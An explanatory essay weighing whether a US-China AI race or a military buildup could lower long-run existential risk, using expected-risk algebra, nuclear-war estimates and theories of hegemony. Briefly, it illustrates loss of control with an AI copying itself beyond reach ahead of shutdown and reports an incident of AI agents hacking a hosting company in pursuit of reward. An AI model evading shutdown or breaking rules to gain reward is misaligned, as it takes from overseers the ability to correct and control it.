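# Can an AI race or a military buildup be justified as a long-term safety measure?

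## The claim that racing can make the world safer

An AI race is a competition to build the most capable AI first, in which at least one side treats the outcome as decisive for national power. Some American officials, company leaders and writers think the United States should race against China, and a few also think an American win would make humanity's long-run future safer. Advocates of military buildups have similarly argued that building fleets and nuclear arsenals now would deter others from fighting later. Critics answer that racing increases the risk of war, AI that humans cannot control, and misuse by whoever wins.

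### The dispute of autumn 2026

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs, for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes this recommendation and defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

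On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed, but President Trump did not. The next day he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. AP also reported his view that winning would help address the technology's risks. A day later he posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and added that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (RedState, *Trump*, 2026).

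In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. On 8 September he told an audience in Washington that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins, according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He added that if China pulled away on AI, nothing else would matter, including the large American defence budget. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes his conclusion: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

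People who wanted to slow down gave different replies. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, told AP that he hoped for a mutual slowdown, since otherwise "we risk running the same race with China". Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, wanted Congress to act so that development could slow. *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), written for The Conversation by a scholar of international relations and technology, argues that slowing America would also slow China, because Chinese firms train their models on the output of American ones. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the company leaders that they set the pace themselves and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. His answer is hard to reconcile with Bessent's view that an American pause would be ruinous, since a pause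 the companies chose freely would be just as ruinous.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent himself said that the US and China would keep competing but would also exchange methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### The basic terms

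Much of the disagreement turns on a few concepts that people in the debate use loosely.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system might, for example, finish in a week weapons research that would take a national laboratory a decade. It would be well beyond AGI, and for now it remains theoretical.

A state that built advanced AI first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. If its AI could find every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher and shoot down any missiles that survived a first strike, the rival's nuclear deterrent would be worthless. Whether any AI could do this is disputed. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence. Hegemony is a weaker position, in which one state dominates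 the international system without ruling it. The usual example is the United States in the decade after the Soviet collapse, when it could not dictate to Russia or China but no coalition could balance its power.

In an arms race, states compete to build up their military capability, each reacting to the other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. Many arms races arise from a security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. A country that buys a missile shield may want only protection, but its neighbour sees a country that could soon attack without fearing retaliation, and orders more missiles. Similar reactions already appear in discussions of AI. NDTV Profit reported that Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, said China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve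 AI dominance". He does not speak for the Chinese government, but his response is what one would expect in a security dilemma.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would qualify, and so would a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if the population survived. A war that killed a hundred million people would be horrific but not existential if the survivors could rebuild.

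Loss of control means AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways humans cannot correct. A clear case would be a system that, before its operators tried to shut it down, had copied itself to machines they could not reach. Rendall and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that current systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. That incident does not meet the definition because humans could still intervene.

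### The chain of premises

With these terms in hand, one can write the safety argument out. Nobody in the September dispute did so. Trump supplied a conclusion, and Bessent supplied a view of how bad losing would be. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay of 2024 comes closer, since he valued an American lead partly because the leader could spend some of it on making AI safe. A full version needs five premises:

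1. A dangerous capability is coming.
2. A worse actor would otherwise get it first.
3. Racing makes the better actor win.
4. The winner can turn its lead into lasting safety.
5. The race itself costs less safety than the win gains.

Each of these five claims can be false even if the other four are true, and the following sections test them. Superintelligence might arrive much later than the racers expect, or matter less. A Chinese lead might be bad for the United States but no worse for humanity over the long run. A front-runner might speed up its rival as well and gain no relative advantage. It might win a lead of a few months and not know how to use that time. Even if all of this went well, the race might still have been a mistake because the risk of war or of losing control of AI was too high.

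A little algebra shows how the premises fit together. Let p be the chance that the better actor gets there first if it races, and q the chance that it does so if it holds back. Let W be the long-run existential risk if the worse actor wins, and B the risk if the better one does. Let C be the extra existential risk that the race creates, whoever wins it. Then racing lowers the total risk only if

(p − q) × (W − B) > C

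Suppose, hypothetically, that racing raises the better actor's chance of winning from 60% to 80%, and that existential risk is ten percentage points lower if that actor wins. The expected safety gain is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or two percentage points, so the race is worth running only if it adds less existential risk than that. This is a demanding condition, given that the assumptions behind the gain are fairly generous to the racer.

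The formula is crude, because there may be more than two contestants and a careless race may do more damage under one winner than under the other. Still, it shows how the argument depends on each premise. If the rival is not really racing, q is already close to one and p can hardly exceed it. If the winner can do nothing lasting with its lead, W and B are nearly equal. In either case the left-hand side shrinks towards zero, but C does not. Bessent's warning, even if entirely correct, is only about how bad a Chinese win would be, not how much racing would reduce the chance of one.

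### Two claims that are easy to confuse with it

Much of what politicians say in favour of racing concerns ordinary national advantages such as growth, revenue, military strength and prestige. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* quotes a post in which Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and predicted that AI and data centres would be the greatest engine of economic development in history. Bloomberg read Bessent's September remarks as a message to Americans who object to data centres near their homes. These are coherent reasons for wanting to win, and voters can judge them as economic or defence policy, but they are separate from the argument that racing reduces the danger from AI. Someone who thinks that AI poses no threat to humanity cannot also defend the race as protection from that threat, though he might still defend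 it as protection from Chinese domination. Trump connects the race to AI safety only in his remark that winning would help with the risks, and AP's report does not include any explanation from him of how it would help.

The other claim is that democracies should keep a general technological lead. One can believe this and still reject a race to superintelligence. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough technological, economic and military capability to deter aggression. He denies that this justifies seeking overwhelming superiority in AI. He asks which capabilities the lead should cover, how large it should be and how long it should last. He also asks why people treat the quality of AI models as decisive when energy, manufacturing, minerals and alliances also make states strong.

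The difference between leading and racing would matter little in practice if any slowdown handed the lead to China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives reasons to doubt that it would. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind the American frontier and estimates that they would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow closely by learning from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese companies would have less to learn from. On this analysis, restrictions on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. These numbers are uncertain because outsiders can only estimate how much Chinese companies gain from following. Even if the numbers are off, a country may be able to stay ahead without going as fast as it can.

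### The case against racing

Rendall and colleagues take the opposing view, arguing that a race to AGI or superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers: a rival might overtake it, the competition might start a war, and humanity might lose control of AI altogether.

Of the three dangers, losing the race is the weakest argument against racing when taken alone. At most one side can win, and it might not be the United States, but an advocate of racing will reply that holding back makes defeat more likely. The argument is stronger when combined with the claim that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence but might start if the United States provokes it. As evidence, Rendall and colleagues note that neither side shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, like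 a country trying to get to superintelligence first. Public behaviour is imperfect evidence of a government's intentions, and even if China is not racing, it does not follow that it wants a slowdown. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) describes official pushback against the idea in Beijing, and scepticism but not rejection among Chinese technologists and policy experts.

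Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. It might tempt a nuclear power that was falling behind to let machines make launch decisions. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each enter a confrontation believing they were the stronger side. A state that saw its rival about to leap ahead might consider a preventive war to stop it from becoming stronger, though they acknowledge reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to picture either country bombing a nuclear-armed opponent's data centres over research that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues worry more about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war.

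Unlike the builders of battleships in older arms races, the developers of a superintelligence could lose control of what they build. Researchers do not yet know how to make sure that a superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intend, which is the problem of alignment. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing would leave less time and money for solving it. Racing would also encourage secrecy, make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety, and favour whichever developer was most willing to cut corners. If they are right, racing would reduce the benefit of winning as well as add to the harms already counted in the inequality, because a winner that cannot control its own AI cannot use its lead to make the world safer, however decent its intentions. The difference between a good winner and a bad one, on which the whole case for racing depends, would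 then largely disappear.

They themselves recommend doing safety research, jointly with China where possible and alone where not, and sharing the results. They cite a Cold War precedent, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. As with nuclear weapons, no state gains when its rival loses control of AI.

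The paper synthesizes other people's arguments and evidence, and it contains no model of the race and no estimate of C. It gives good reason to think that racing would be dangerous. Showing that racing would be *more* dangerous than holding back also requires assessing the risks of holding back, which may leave several rival powers developing AI for decades, with some risk each year.

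## Comparing a risk taken now with risks that continue

A race concentrates most of its danger in a few years, while the danger of holding back is spread over decades. To judge which is safer, we have to estimate the chance of catastrophe under each over the same period.

### One-off and continuing risk

According to EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have been the first to distinguish one-off risks from continuing ones, in his book *Superintelligence*. A one-off risk, or "transition risk", comes from going through a change, such as switching on the first superintelligence. A continuing risk, or "state risk", comes from remaining in some condition, and it grows with time. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029.

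Every year that a continuing risk goes unreduced adds to the total danger, which is a reason to hurry. The danger of a one-off step does not generally depend on how long the step takes, so whether to wait depends on the case. For example, waiting ten years to build a superintelligence would be safer if research in that time made it easier to control, but not if the delay only let builders who are more reckless catch up.

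The arithmetic is simple. If the risk is r every year, the chance of surviving t years is

(1 − r)^t

and a one-off risk of k multiplies that chance by (1 − k).

Suppose, as an invented example, that the world faces a 1% risk of existential catastrophe every year. Its chance of lasting a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the accumulated risk is about 63%. A government proposes a policy that carries a one-off risk of 10% but will, if all goes well, cut the annual risk to 0.2%. The chance of lasting the century would then be 0.9 × 0.998^100, or about 74%. Although the policy sounds reckless, it would more than halve the accumulated risk, to about 26%.

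It does so only because the safer state lasts the whole century. Suppose that it ends after T years and the annual risk goes back to 1%. The policy breaks even when

0.9 × 0.998^T = 0.99^T

which gives a T of about 13 years. One can get nearly the same answer by dividing the one-off risk by the yearly reduction (10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5). If the new order collapses after five years, the world has run a 10% risk in order to avoid one of about 4%. And if the policy only brings the annual risk down to 0.8%, the improvement has to last 52 years. An advocate who says how dangerous the present is, and how safe the world would be after an American win, has therefore left out a number that the argument cannot do without.

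The 10% must also be risk that the policy *adds*. If somebody will eventually build superintelligence, holding back only delays that step, so the calculation should include only the extra danger from taking it in a hurry or under worse conditions.

### How likely is nuclear war in a given year?

Nuclear war is probably the best-studied continuing risk that humans have created, and it gives some idea of how well anyone can estimate r. Researchers can't estimate the rate directly from the historical record because nuclear powers have never fought a large-scale war with each other. They have used two main methods instead.

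One way to estimate the risk of nuclear war is to break the path to it into steps. Martin Hellman of Stanford did this for crises like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He estimated that each year has a 6% chance of an event that could start such a crisis, that a third of these events lead to a major crisis, and that 10% to 50% of major crises lead to the use of a nuclear weapon. Multiplying these gives a 0.2% to 1% chance of nuclear use a year. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* cites his lower figure of 0.02% to 0.5% a year for an American-Russian nuclear war that starts this way. Breaking the estimate into steps lets critics see which one to challenge. The weakest is the step from a major crisis to nuclear use, because the world has had very few crises of that kind.

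The other method is to ask people. Luisa Rodriguez of Rethink Priorities, a research group, averaged historical evidence, expert opinion and forecasts. In Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a team of professional forecasters judged the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 to be similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War. The Open Nuclear Network (2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, about the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median expert said 5%, the median superforecaster 1% and the median member of the American public 10%. The median participant across the first two groups spent nine hours on the project's two surveys. The physicist David Gross has suggested that the risk of nuclear war is about 2% a year, a figure he called crude, according to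 Particle.news' *Nobel Physicist David Gross Puts Nuclear-War Risk at 2% a Year*.

Converting these to yearly rates, and then assuming that the rates never change, gives the following:

| Estimate | Event | Per year | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross, in Particle.news | Nuclear war | 2% | 87% |
| Rethink Priorities | Any nuclear war | 1.1% | 67% |
| Rethink Priorities | American-Russian nuclear war | 0.38% | 32% |
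| Metaculus | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.35% | 30% |
| Open Nuclear Network, experts | At least 10 million deaths | about 0.25% | 23% |
| Open Nuclear Network, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths | about 0.05% | 5% |
| Toby Ord, in Shulman and Thornley | Full-scale nuclear war | about 0.05% | 5% |
| Hellman, in Shulman and Thornley | American-Russian war from a Cuba-type crisis | 0.02–0.5% | 2–39% |

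Some of the spread comes from differences in the event being estimated, but much of it is disagreement. A study by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how, in March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated a Londoner's chance of dying in a Russian nuclear strike within a month. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest. The study also found "an extraordinary level of uncertainty" in numerical assessments of escalation.

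For a given average annual risk, such uncertainty lowers the risk over a century. Suppose that the annual risk is equally likely to be 1.9% or 0.1%. The average is 1%, but the risk over a century is 47%, compared with 63% if the annual risk were known to be 1%. The total is lower because the world will probably survive at the lower rate, and once a catastrophe has happened at the higher rate, the remaining years add no further risk. Someone who averages several very different estimates and compounds the result over a hundred years will therefore overstate the danger of leaving things as they are, and with it the case for a drastic remedy.

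A worse mistake is to confuse nuclear war with existential catastrophe. Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war will destroy humanity's long-term potential at only about one in a thousand. Using the second figure, a policy that eliminated this danger but carried a one-off 10% existential risk from AI would need more than 10,000 years to break even. If one instead counts any catastrophe that kills billions, and uses the estimate of 0.38% a year for an American-Russian war, the same policy breaks even in about 28 years. Either measure is defensible, but both sides of the comparison have to use the same one. Ord's figure also doesn't account for how much more vulnerable a world wrecked by nuclear war would be to other disasters.

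### Passing the risk to later generations

Even the low rates in the table add up if states keep nuclear weapons for long enough. Rendall (2007), in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, builds a moral argument on this fact. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that nuclear weapons make great-power war very unlikely, as defenders of deterrence claim. But at 1% a year, which he thinks a reasonable guess for the Cold War, the accumulated risk passes 50% after 69 years. If states keep large arsenals for centuries, and the risk does not steadily fall, a catastrophic war becomes close to certain.

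Deterrence benefits those who live before it fails, but the people harmed by its failure include everyone born afterwards into a ruined world they had no part in making. Rendall compares this with running up debts or burning fossil fuels, and argues that it is wrong on any of several theories of justice. People who did not know whether they would be born in 1960, 2400 or 3700 would not agree to it. A utilitarian would find that centuries of suffering outweigh a few generations of peace. In response to those who say that deterrence also protects liberty, Rendall asks whether the Crusaders would have had the right to risk a nuclear holocaust to keep Jerusalem.

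He stops short of proposing full disarmament because he doubts that nuclear states could disarm reliably. In a crisis they might rush to rearm, which could itself start a war. He instead wants the United States and Russia to cut their arsenals to around 200 warheads each, even if that made war somewhat more likely, because he thinks a small war sooner is better than an unlimited one later. An advocate of racing could argue from the same principle that if people today ought to accept more danger so that their descendants face less, then a dangerous race might be a duty. The inference fails because, unlike a cut in arsenals, a race to superintelligence does not limit the damage if it goes wrong.

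The best reply to Rendall is that the yearly risk can fall. The political scientist Joseph Nye has long relied on a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the annual risk of nuclear war starts at 1% and falls each year to 80% of what it was the year before, the yearly risks add up to 1% ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5%, so the total risk for all time is just under 5%. "We can live moral lives with that probability," Nye (2022) concluded. Rendall himself raises a related objection, that a stable standoff may give trade and democracy time to make war obsolete, and that a botched attempt at deep cuts could interrupt this.

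Garwin's calculation refutes the idea that disaster is mathematically inevitable, but it assumes that the risk falls by 20% every year. That is extremely fast, and Rendall calls it "optimistic even for a liberal". If the risk fell by 2% a year, the total would be about 39%. The risk also does not seem to have fallen by 20% a year. Nye used the calculation in a 1986 book. If the risk had been 1% then and had fallen by 20% each year, it would have been about one in 300,000 by 2022. The Metaculus forecasters put it roughly a thousand times higher. Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised the risk that year, but not by a factor of a thousand.

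*Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (Nye, 2023) argues more modestly that some risk is unavoidable and that the moral task is to find the best way of lowering it. Joan Rohlfing of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, answered that Nye's conditions for just deterrence are laudable but not achievable, and that they rest on flawed assumptions (Rohlfing, 2023). Neither disputes that the total risk depends on whether the annual risk falls, and how quickly.

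### The time of perils

Many people who worry about human extinction make an assumption like Nye's about existential risk as a whole. They think the risk is high now, because humanity has acquired dangerous technologies faster than it has learned to manage them, but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this dangerous period the time of perils. Anyone who defends a one-off gamble by pointing to the millions of years that might follow is assuming that the risk will fall in this way.

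Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, shows how much depends on the assumption. In his simplest model every century of human life has the same value v, and the risk of extinction is a constant r per century. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) / r

If the risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four times as much as one century, since humanity will probably not last much longer than that. Halving the risk in this century alone is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 2%, because a higher risk means there is more to prevent but also a shorter expected future for those who are saved.

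Thorstad then lets the risk fall after a perilous period. In this case, reducing risk now has astronomical benefits only if the period is short and the world after it is extremely safe. For example, a policy might reduce this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. If the perilous period lasts two centuries and the risk afterwards is 0.01% per century, the policy is worth as much as 160 centuries of human life. If the later risk is 1% per century, it is worth 1.6 centuries. If the perilous period lasts fifty centuries, the policy is worth about a tenth of a century however safe the world becomes afterwards, because humanity is very unlikely to survive that long.

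By this standard, the "safer state" in the invented example is still perilous, because a risk of 0.2% a year comes to about 18% a century. If that state lasted indefinitely, the policy would lengthen humanity's expected future from about 100 years to about 450. That is a big improvement, but the policy would have to cut the annual risk to 0.001% for the expected future to reach even 90,000 years.

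Thorstad examines three arguments that risk will fall so far and finds none of them strong enough. The first is that humanity will grow wiser. He objects that its defenders say little about how this would happen, and that the trends they can point to, such as better reasoning or more patient institutions, are too modest. Greater unity among nations would help, but it would give a country with a twentieth of the world's people at most twenty times as much reason to care about everyone's survival.

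The second argument is economic and comes from a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote the 2024 essay in favour of an American lead in AI. In his model, risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they spend more on safety and eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he objects that the dangers people now fear most, rogue AI and engineered diseases, come from new technology and not from consumption. Safety technology may also be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could steer one towards the Earth. The result also depends on societies dividing their resources in the best way, but each nation has a motive to leave safety to others, and a race makes this problem worse.

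The third argument is that humanity will spread to other planets. Thorstad accepts that this would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably take over a colony on Mars too.

These criticisms show that the time of perils hypothesis is poorly supported, but not that it is false. Thorstad also sets aside the argument closest to the hopes of some advocates of racing, that AI could end the perils by putting civilisation under a single controller. If that argument fails too, nobody can justify a large one-off risk by appealing to the size of the future. The benefit of winning a race would be the catastrophes avoided while the improvement lasted, and advocates would have to estimate how long that would be. Racing might still pass the test, since the improvement would have to last only thirteen years. But a person who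 thinks that the world is very dangerous and will remain so has less reason than an optimist to gamble for the sake of the far future.

### How much future people count

The calculations above give a year of human survival in 2126 the same value as one in 2026, but governments discount future benefits. According to Shulman and Thornley, the US Environmental Protection Agency uses rates of 2% and 3% a year, and the White House office that reviews regulations tells agencies to use 3% and 7%. At 7%, saving one life today counts as much as saving nearly 870 lives a century from now.

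Two reasons for discounting future benefits bear on survival. The first is uncertainty. A benefit due in a hundred years is worth less if there may be nobody left to enjoy it. The survival formula already accounts for this, and Thorstad points out that a high level of existential risk greatly reduces the value of the far future without any further adjustment. The second is pure time preference, the view that later benefits matter less simply because they are later. Many philosophers find this hard to defend, since a child who dies in 2126 loses as much as a child who dies today.

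Discounting the future makes it harder to justify taking a risk now for safety later. In the invented example, if each year of survival is equally good before discounting, a 3% annual discount rate means the safer state must last about 18 years instead of 13 to make up for the initial risk. At 7% it must last roughly 40 years, and at 8% the initial risk outweighs the benefit even if the safety is permanent. So an official who applies the government's highest discount rate to dams and pollution rules, but none to an AI race, needs to explain the difference.

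Longtermists, who are especially concerned with making humanity's long-term future go well, often reject pure time preference. Some also hold that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley argue that a democratic government cannot base its policy on that premise, because the premise would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive for tiny reductions in existential risk. They think a government that followed it would raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and pay for colonies of people permanently cut off from the rest of the world so that someone could rebuild after a disaster. Voters would not tolerate this for long, and there are moral objections to imposing it on them.

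They argue that much prevention passes the cost-benefit test that governments already use for road safety. They consider a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, including AI safety research and keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The set would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that it would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About four-fifths of the benefit goes to Americans alive today.

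The result depends on the 0.1-point reduction, a judgement that Shulman and Thornley admit they do not fully defend. They regard it as cautious, and their own best guess is five times higher. They also think that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would remove nearly as much existential risk as one guided by longtermist principles, because the least expensive measures provide most of the reduction. Citizens who care about the far future could pay a little extra to protect it. A contribution of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build large refuges.

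The same calculation weakens the case for a race. A policy that added ten percentage points to the risk of such a catastrophe this year would cost Americans about $127 trillion, a hundred times what a 0.1-point cut is worth before discounting. That figure is rough, because officials derive the value of a life from what people will pay to avoid much smaller risks. An advocate of racing can reply that people now alive also bear the continuing risk, and that most of them will still be alive in thirteen years. This is fair if the annual risk really is around 1% and victory would cut it by four-fifths for at least that long. If the benefit takes three centuries to outweigh the added risk, the people who bear that risk will not live to see it, and most of them live in countries that had no vote on whether to race.

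## Why one state's dominance might lower long-run risk

Even a very dangerous race could be worth running if the winner then made the world much safer for a long time. Some writers think winning an arms race early can prevent a worse one later. Others think a single dominant state or a world government would keep the peace better than rival powers can. Advocates of an American lead in AI draw on both ideas and add that a democracy would use its dominance better than a dictatorship would.

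### Racing early to prevent a worse race

Matthew Gentzel, who has defended arms races that end arms races, accepts that racing usually wastes resources and makes everyone less safe. He still thinks it may make sense for a state to race if it expects to win now and a worse race is inevitable later. For example, he suggests that if the United States had kept building up its forces after 1945, it might have been able to stop the Soviet Union from getting nuclear weapons, and the world might have avoided the huge arsenals of the Cold War. He has since conceded that people can reasonably dispute this example.

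A great deal depends on the word "inevitable". Let e be the risk of catastrophe from the early race and l the risk from the later one. Let m be the chance that the later race would happen if nobody raced now, and s the chance that an early win would prevent it. The early race lowers the total risk only if

e < m × s × l

Suppose the early race carries a 2% risk and the later one 10%. If the later race is certain to come and an early win is certain to prevent it, racing now cuts the risk from 10% to 2%. But if the later race is only 50% likely, and an early win would prevent it only 40% of the time, racing now removes 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 2 percentage points of later risk, the same amount it adds. So Gentzel's principle can justify racing for a state with good evidence that a worse race is coming and that an early win would prevent it, but a state that merely fears a worse race has a much weaker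 case.

Gentzel also argues that a few competitors can coordinate more easily than many. If the superpowers had developed nuclear weapons slowly, many other countries might have acquired them at about the same time, which would have made deterrence and treaties harder to arrange. Two nuclear powers have one relationship to manage, while today's nine have 36. He also thinks an early race makes it more expensive for newcomers to join.

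But front-runners often make a race easier to join, because they show that a thing is possible and others copy it. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind if they could not learn from American models, which suggests that this is happening in AI. Gentzel acknowledges part of the problem. He thinks rivals will give up only if they believe the leader's advantage will last. Otherwise, a display of superiority may spur them on, as the Soviet satellite Sputnik spurred the United States in 1957. The point about numbers still holds, but it supports negotiating early at least as well as racing early, since a treaty is also easier to reach before more countries have joined.

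His last argument is that an early race takes place while the technology is still weak. If a shortage of computing power is holding AI back, researchers who work out the algorithms now will make their mistakes on machines that cannot do much harm. If they found the same algorithms twenty years later, when powerful chips were widely available, a badly designed system might be dangerous before anyone had studied a weaker version of it.

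This assumes that racing doesn't affect the supply of hardware, but it now does. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, describes the contest for global leadership as "in large part a race for compute". Companies that race to buy and build chips are removing the limit that was supposed to keep an early race safe. Still, Gentzel is right that a pause could be worse than steady progress if it stopped work on algorithms while chips piled up, and then ended suddenly.

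Gentzel qualifies all three arguments by saying that whether a race does any good depends mainly on whether the better side wins and remains better afterwards. If the race is very risky at the start, or a worse actor is likely to win, he would rather strengthen cooperation. He also says it may be better to delay technologies that concentrate power if governments are likely to be wiser in future. Someone who accepts Rendall and colleagues' warnings about war and loss of control could therefore agree with Gentzel's principles and still oppose an AI race.

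### Order under a dominant state

Political scientists call the international system anarchic because no government stands above states. According to hegemonic stability theory, a dominant state can do some of what a world government would do. It gains so much from open sea lanes, secure trade and the absence of major wars that it is willing to maintain them even when other states contribute little. Robert Gilpin set out a well-known version of the theory in 1981.

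Wohlforth's *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) applied similar reasoning to the United States. It argued that a unipolar world, one with a single great power, is durable and peaceful. No other state can hope to defeat the leader, so none has a reason to start a contest for first place, and such contests have led to some of the worst wars in history. The leader can also protect other states from one another, which gives them less reason to arm. Japan, for example, could build nuclear weapons quickly but has relied on an American security guarantee instead, so its neighbours have one fewer nuclear power to worry about.

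The best-known reply, Monteiro's *Unrest Assured*, counts the wars that great powers fought under each kind of system. Its unit is the "great-power year", so a year with six great powers counts six times. The last row of the table recalculates his figures by calendar year.

| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two great powers, 1946–1989 | One great power, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
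| Share of them spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |
| Wars per calendar year | 25% | 7% | 18% |

The United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years after 1989, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Monteiro concludes that on these measures unipolarity is the most conflict-prone of the three systems. He treats the fourth row as the yearly chance that a war involving any great power will break out, but it is the yearly chance for each great power. Per calendar year, such wars began most often when there were several great powers and least often when there were two. That ranking supports neither Monteiro's claim that unipolarity is the worst system nor Wohlforth's claim that it is the best.

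Monteiro also explains why a dominant state might keep fighting. During the Cold War, a small country threatened by one superpower could look to the other for help. In a unipolar world it has nobody to turn to and cannot be sure what the dominant state intends. It may therefore build up its forces or seek nuclear weapons, and the dominant state may go to war to stop it. If the dominant state withdraws from a region instead, the countries there may fight each other.

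Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, answered that the period since 1990 has been the most peaceful on record by almost any other measure, including the number of wars and a person's chance of dying in one. He called Monteiro's measure "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He also conceded two gaps in his own theory. It covered only conflict among the major powers, and it can explain their peace only by assuming that the leading state chooses to protect important regions, which it might stop doing.

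For someone concerned with existential risk, Wohlforth has the stronger argument. The wars in Monteiro's count killed a great many people, but none came close to threatening humanity, and Monteiro agrees that war between great powers cannot happen in a unipolar world. His agreement gives Wohlforth less support than it seems to, however, because a unipolar world by definition has only one great power. Monteiro classes Russia and China after 1990 as "major powers", which could deter the United States but could not project force across the world as it could. A nuclear war between the United States and Russia in 1995 would therefore not have been a great-power war in his sense, however many people it killed.

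Dominance is also temporary. Monteiro quotes Wohlforth's 1999 prediction that no state was likely to challenge the United States in any of the underlying elements of power for "many decades". In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro also thought American preponderance could last, though he expected frequent conflict. But Toft's *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity* already describes the emergence of "post-unipolar" politics, and American officials now speak of China as a country that might win the most important technological contest of the age. If unipolarity lasted about thirty years, that was well over the thirteen years that the hypothetical policy in the previous section needed to break even. But that policy cut the annual risk by four-fifths, and nobody has shown that American dominance reduced risk by a similar amount.

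A chapter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, makes a different case against primacy, the strategy of preserving American dominance through alliances and forces overseas. It argues that most states have little to gain from conquest and would keep the peace without American help, while a few are too determined for American threats to stop them. Primacy would therefore make a difference only with states aggressive enough to need deterring but cautious enough to be deterred. The chapter calls this the "Goldilocks problem" and argues that there are probably few such states.

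Primacy can also draw the dominant state into other states' disputes, because it depends on others believing that the dominant state will keep its promises. In the 1950s, the United States raised the risk of great-power war, which its strategy was meant to reduce, by threatening nuclear war over small islands off the Chinese coast. The islands had no military value, but the US ally Chiang Kai-shek refused to give them up.

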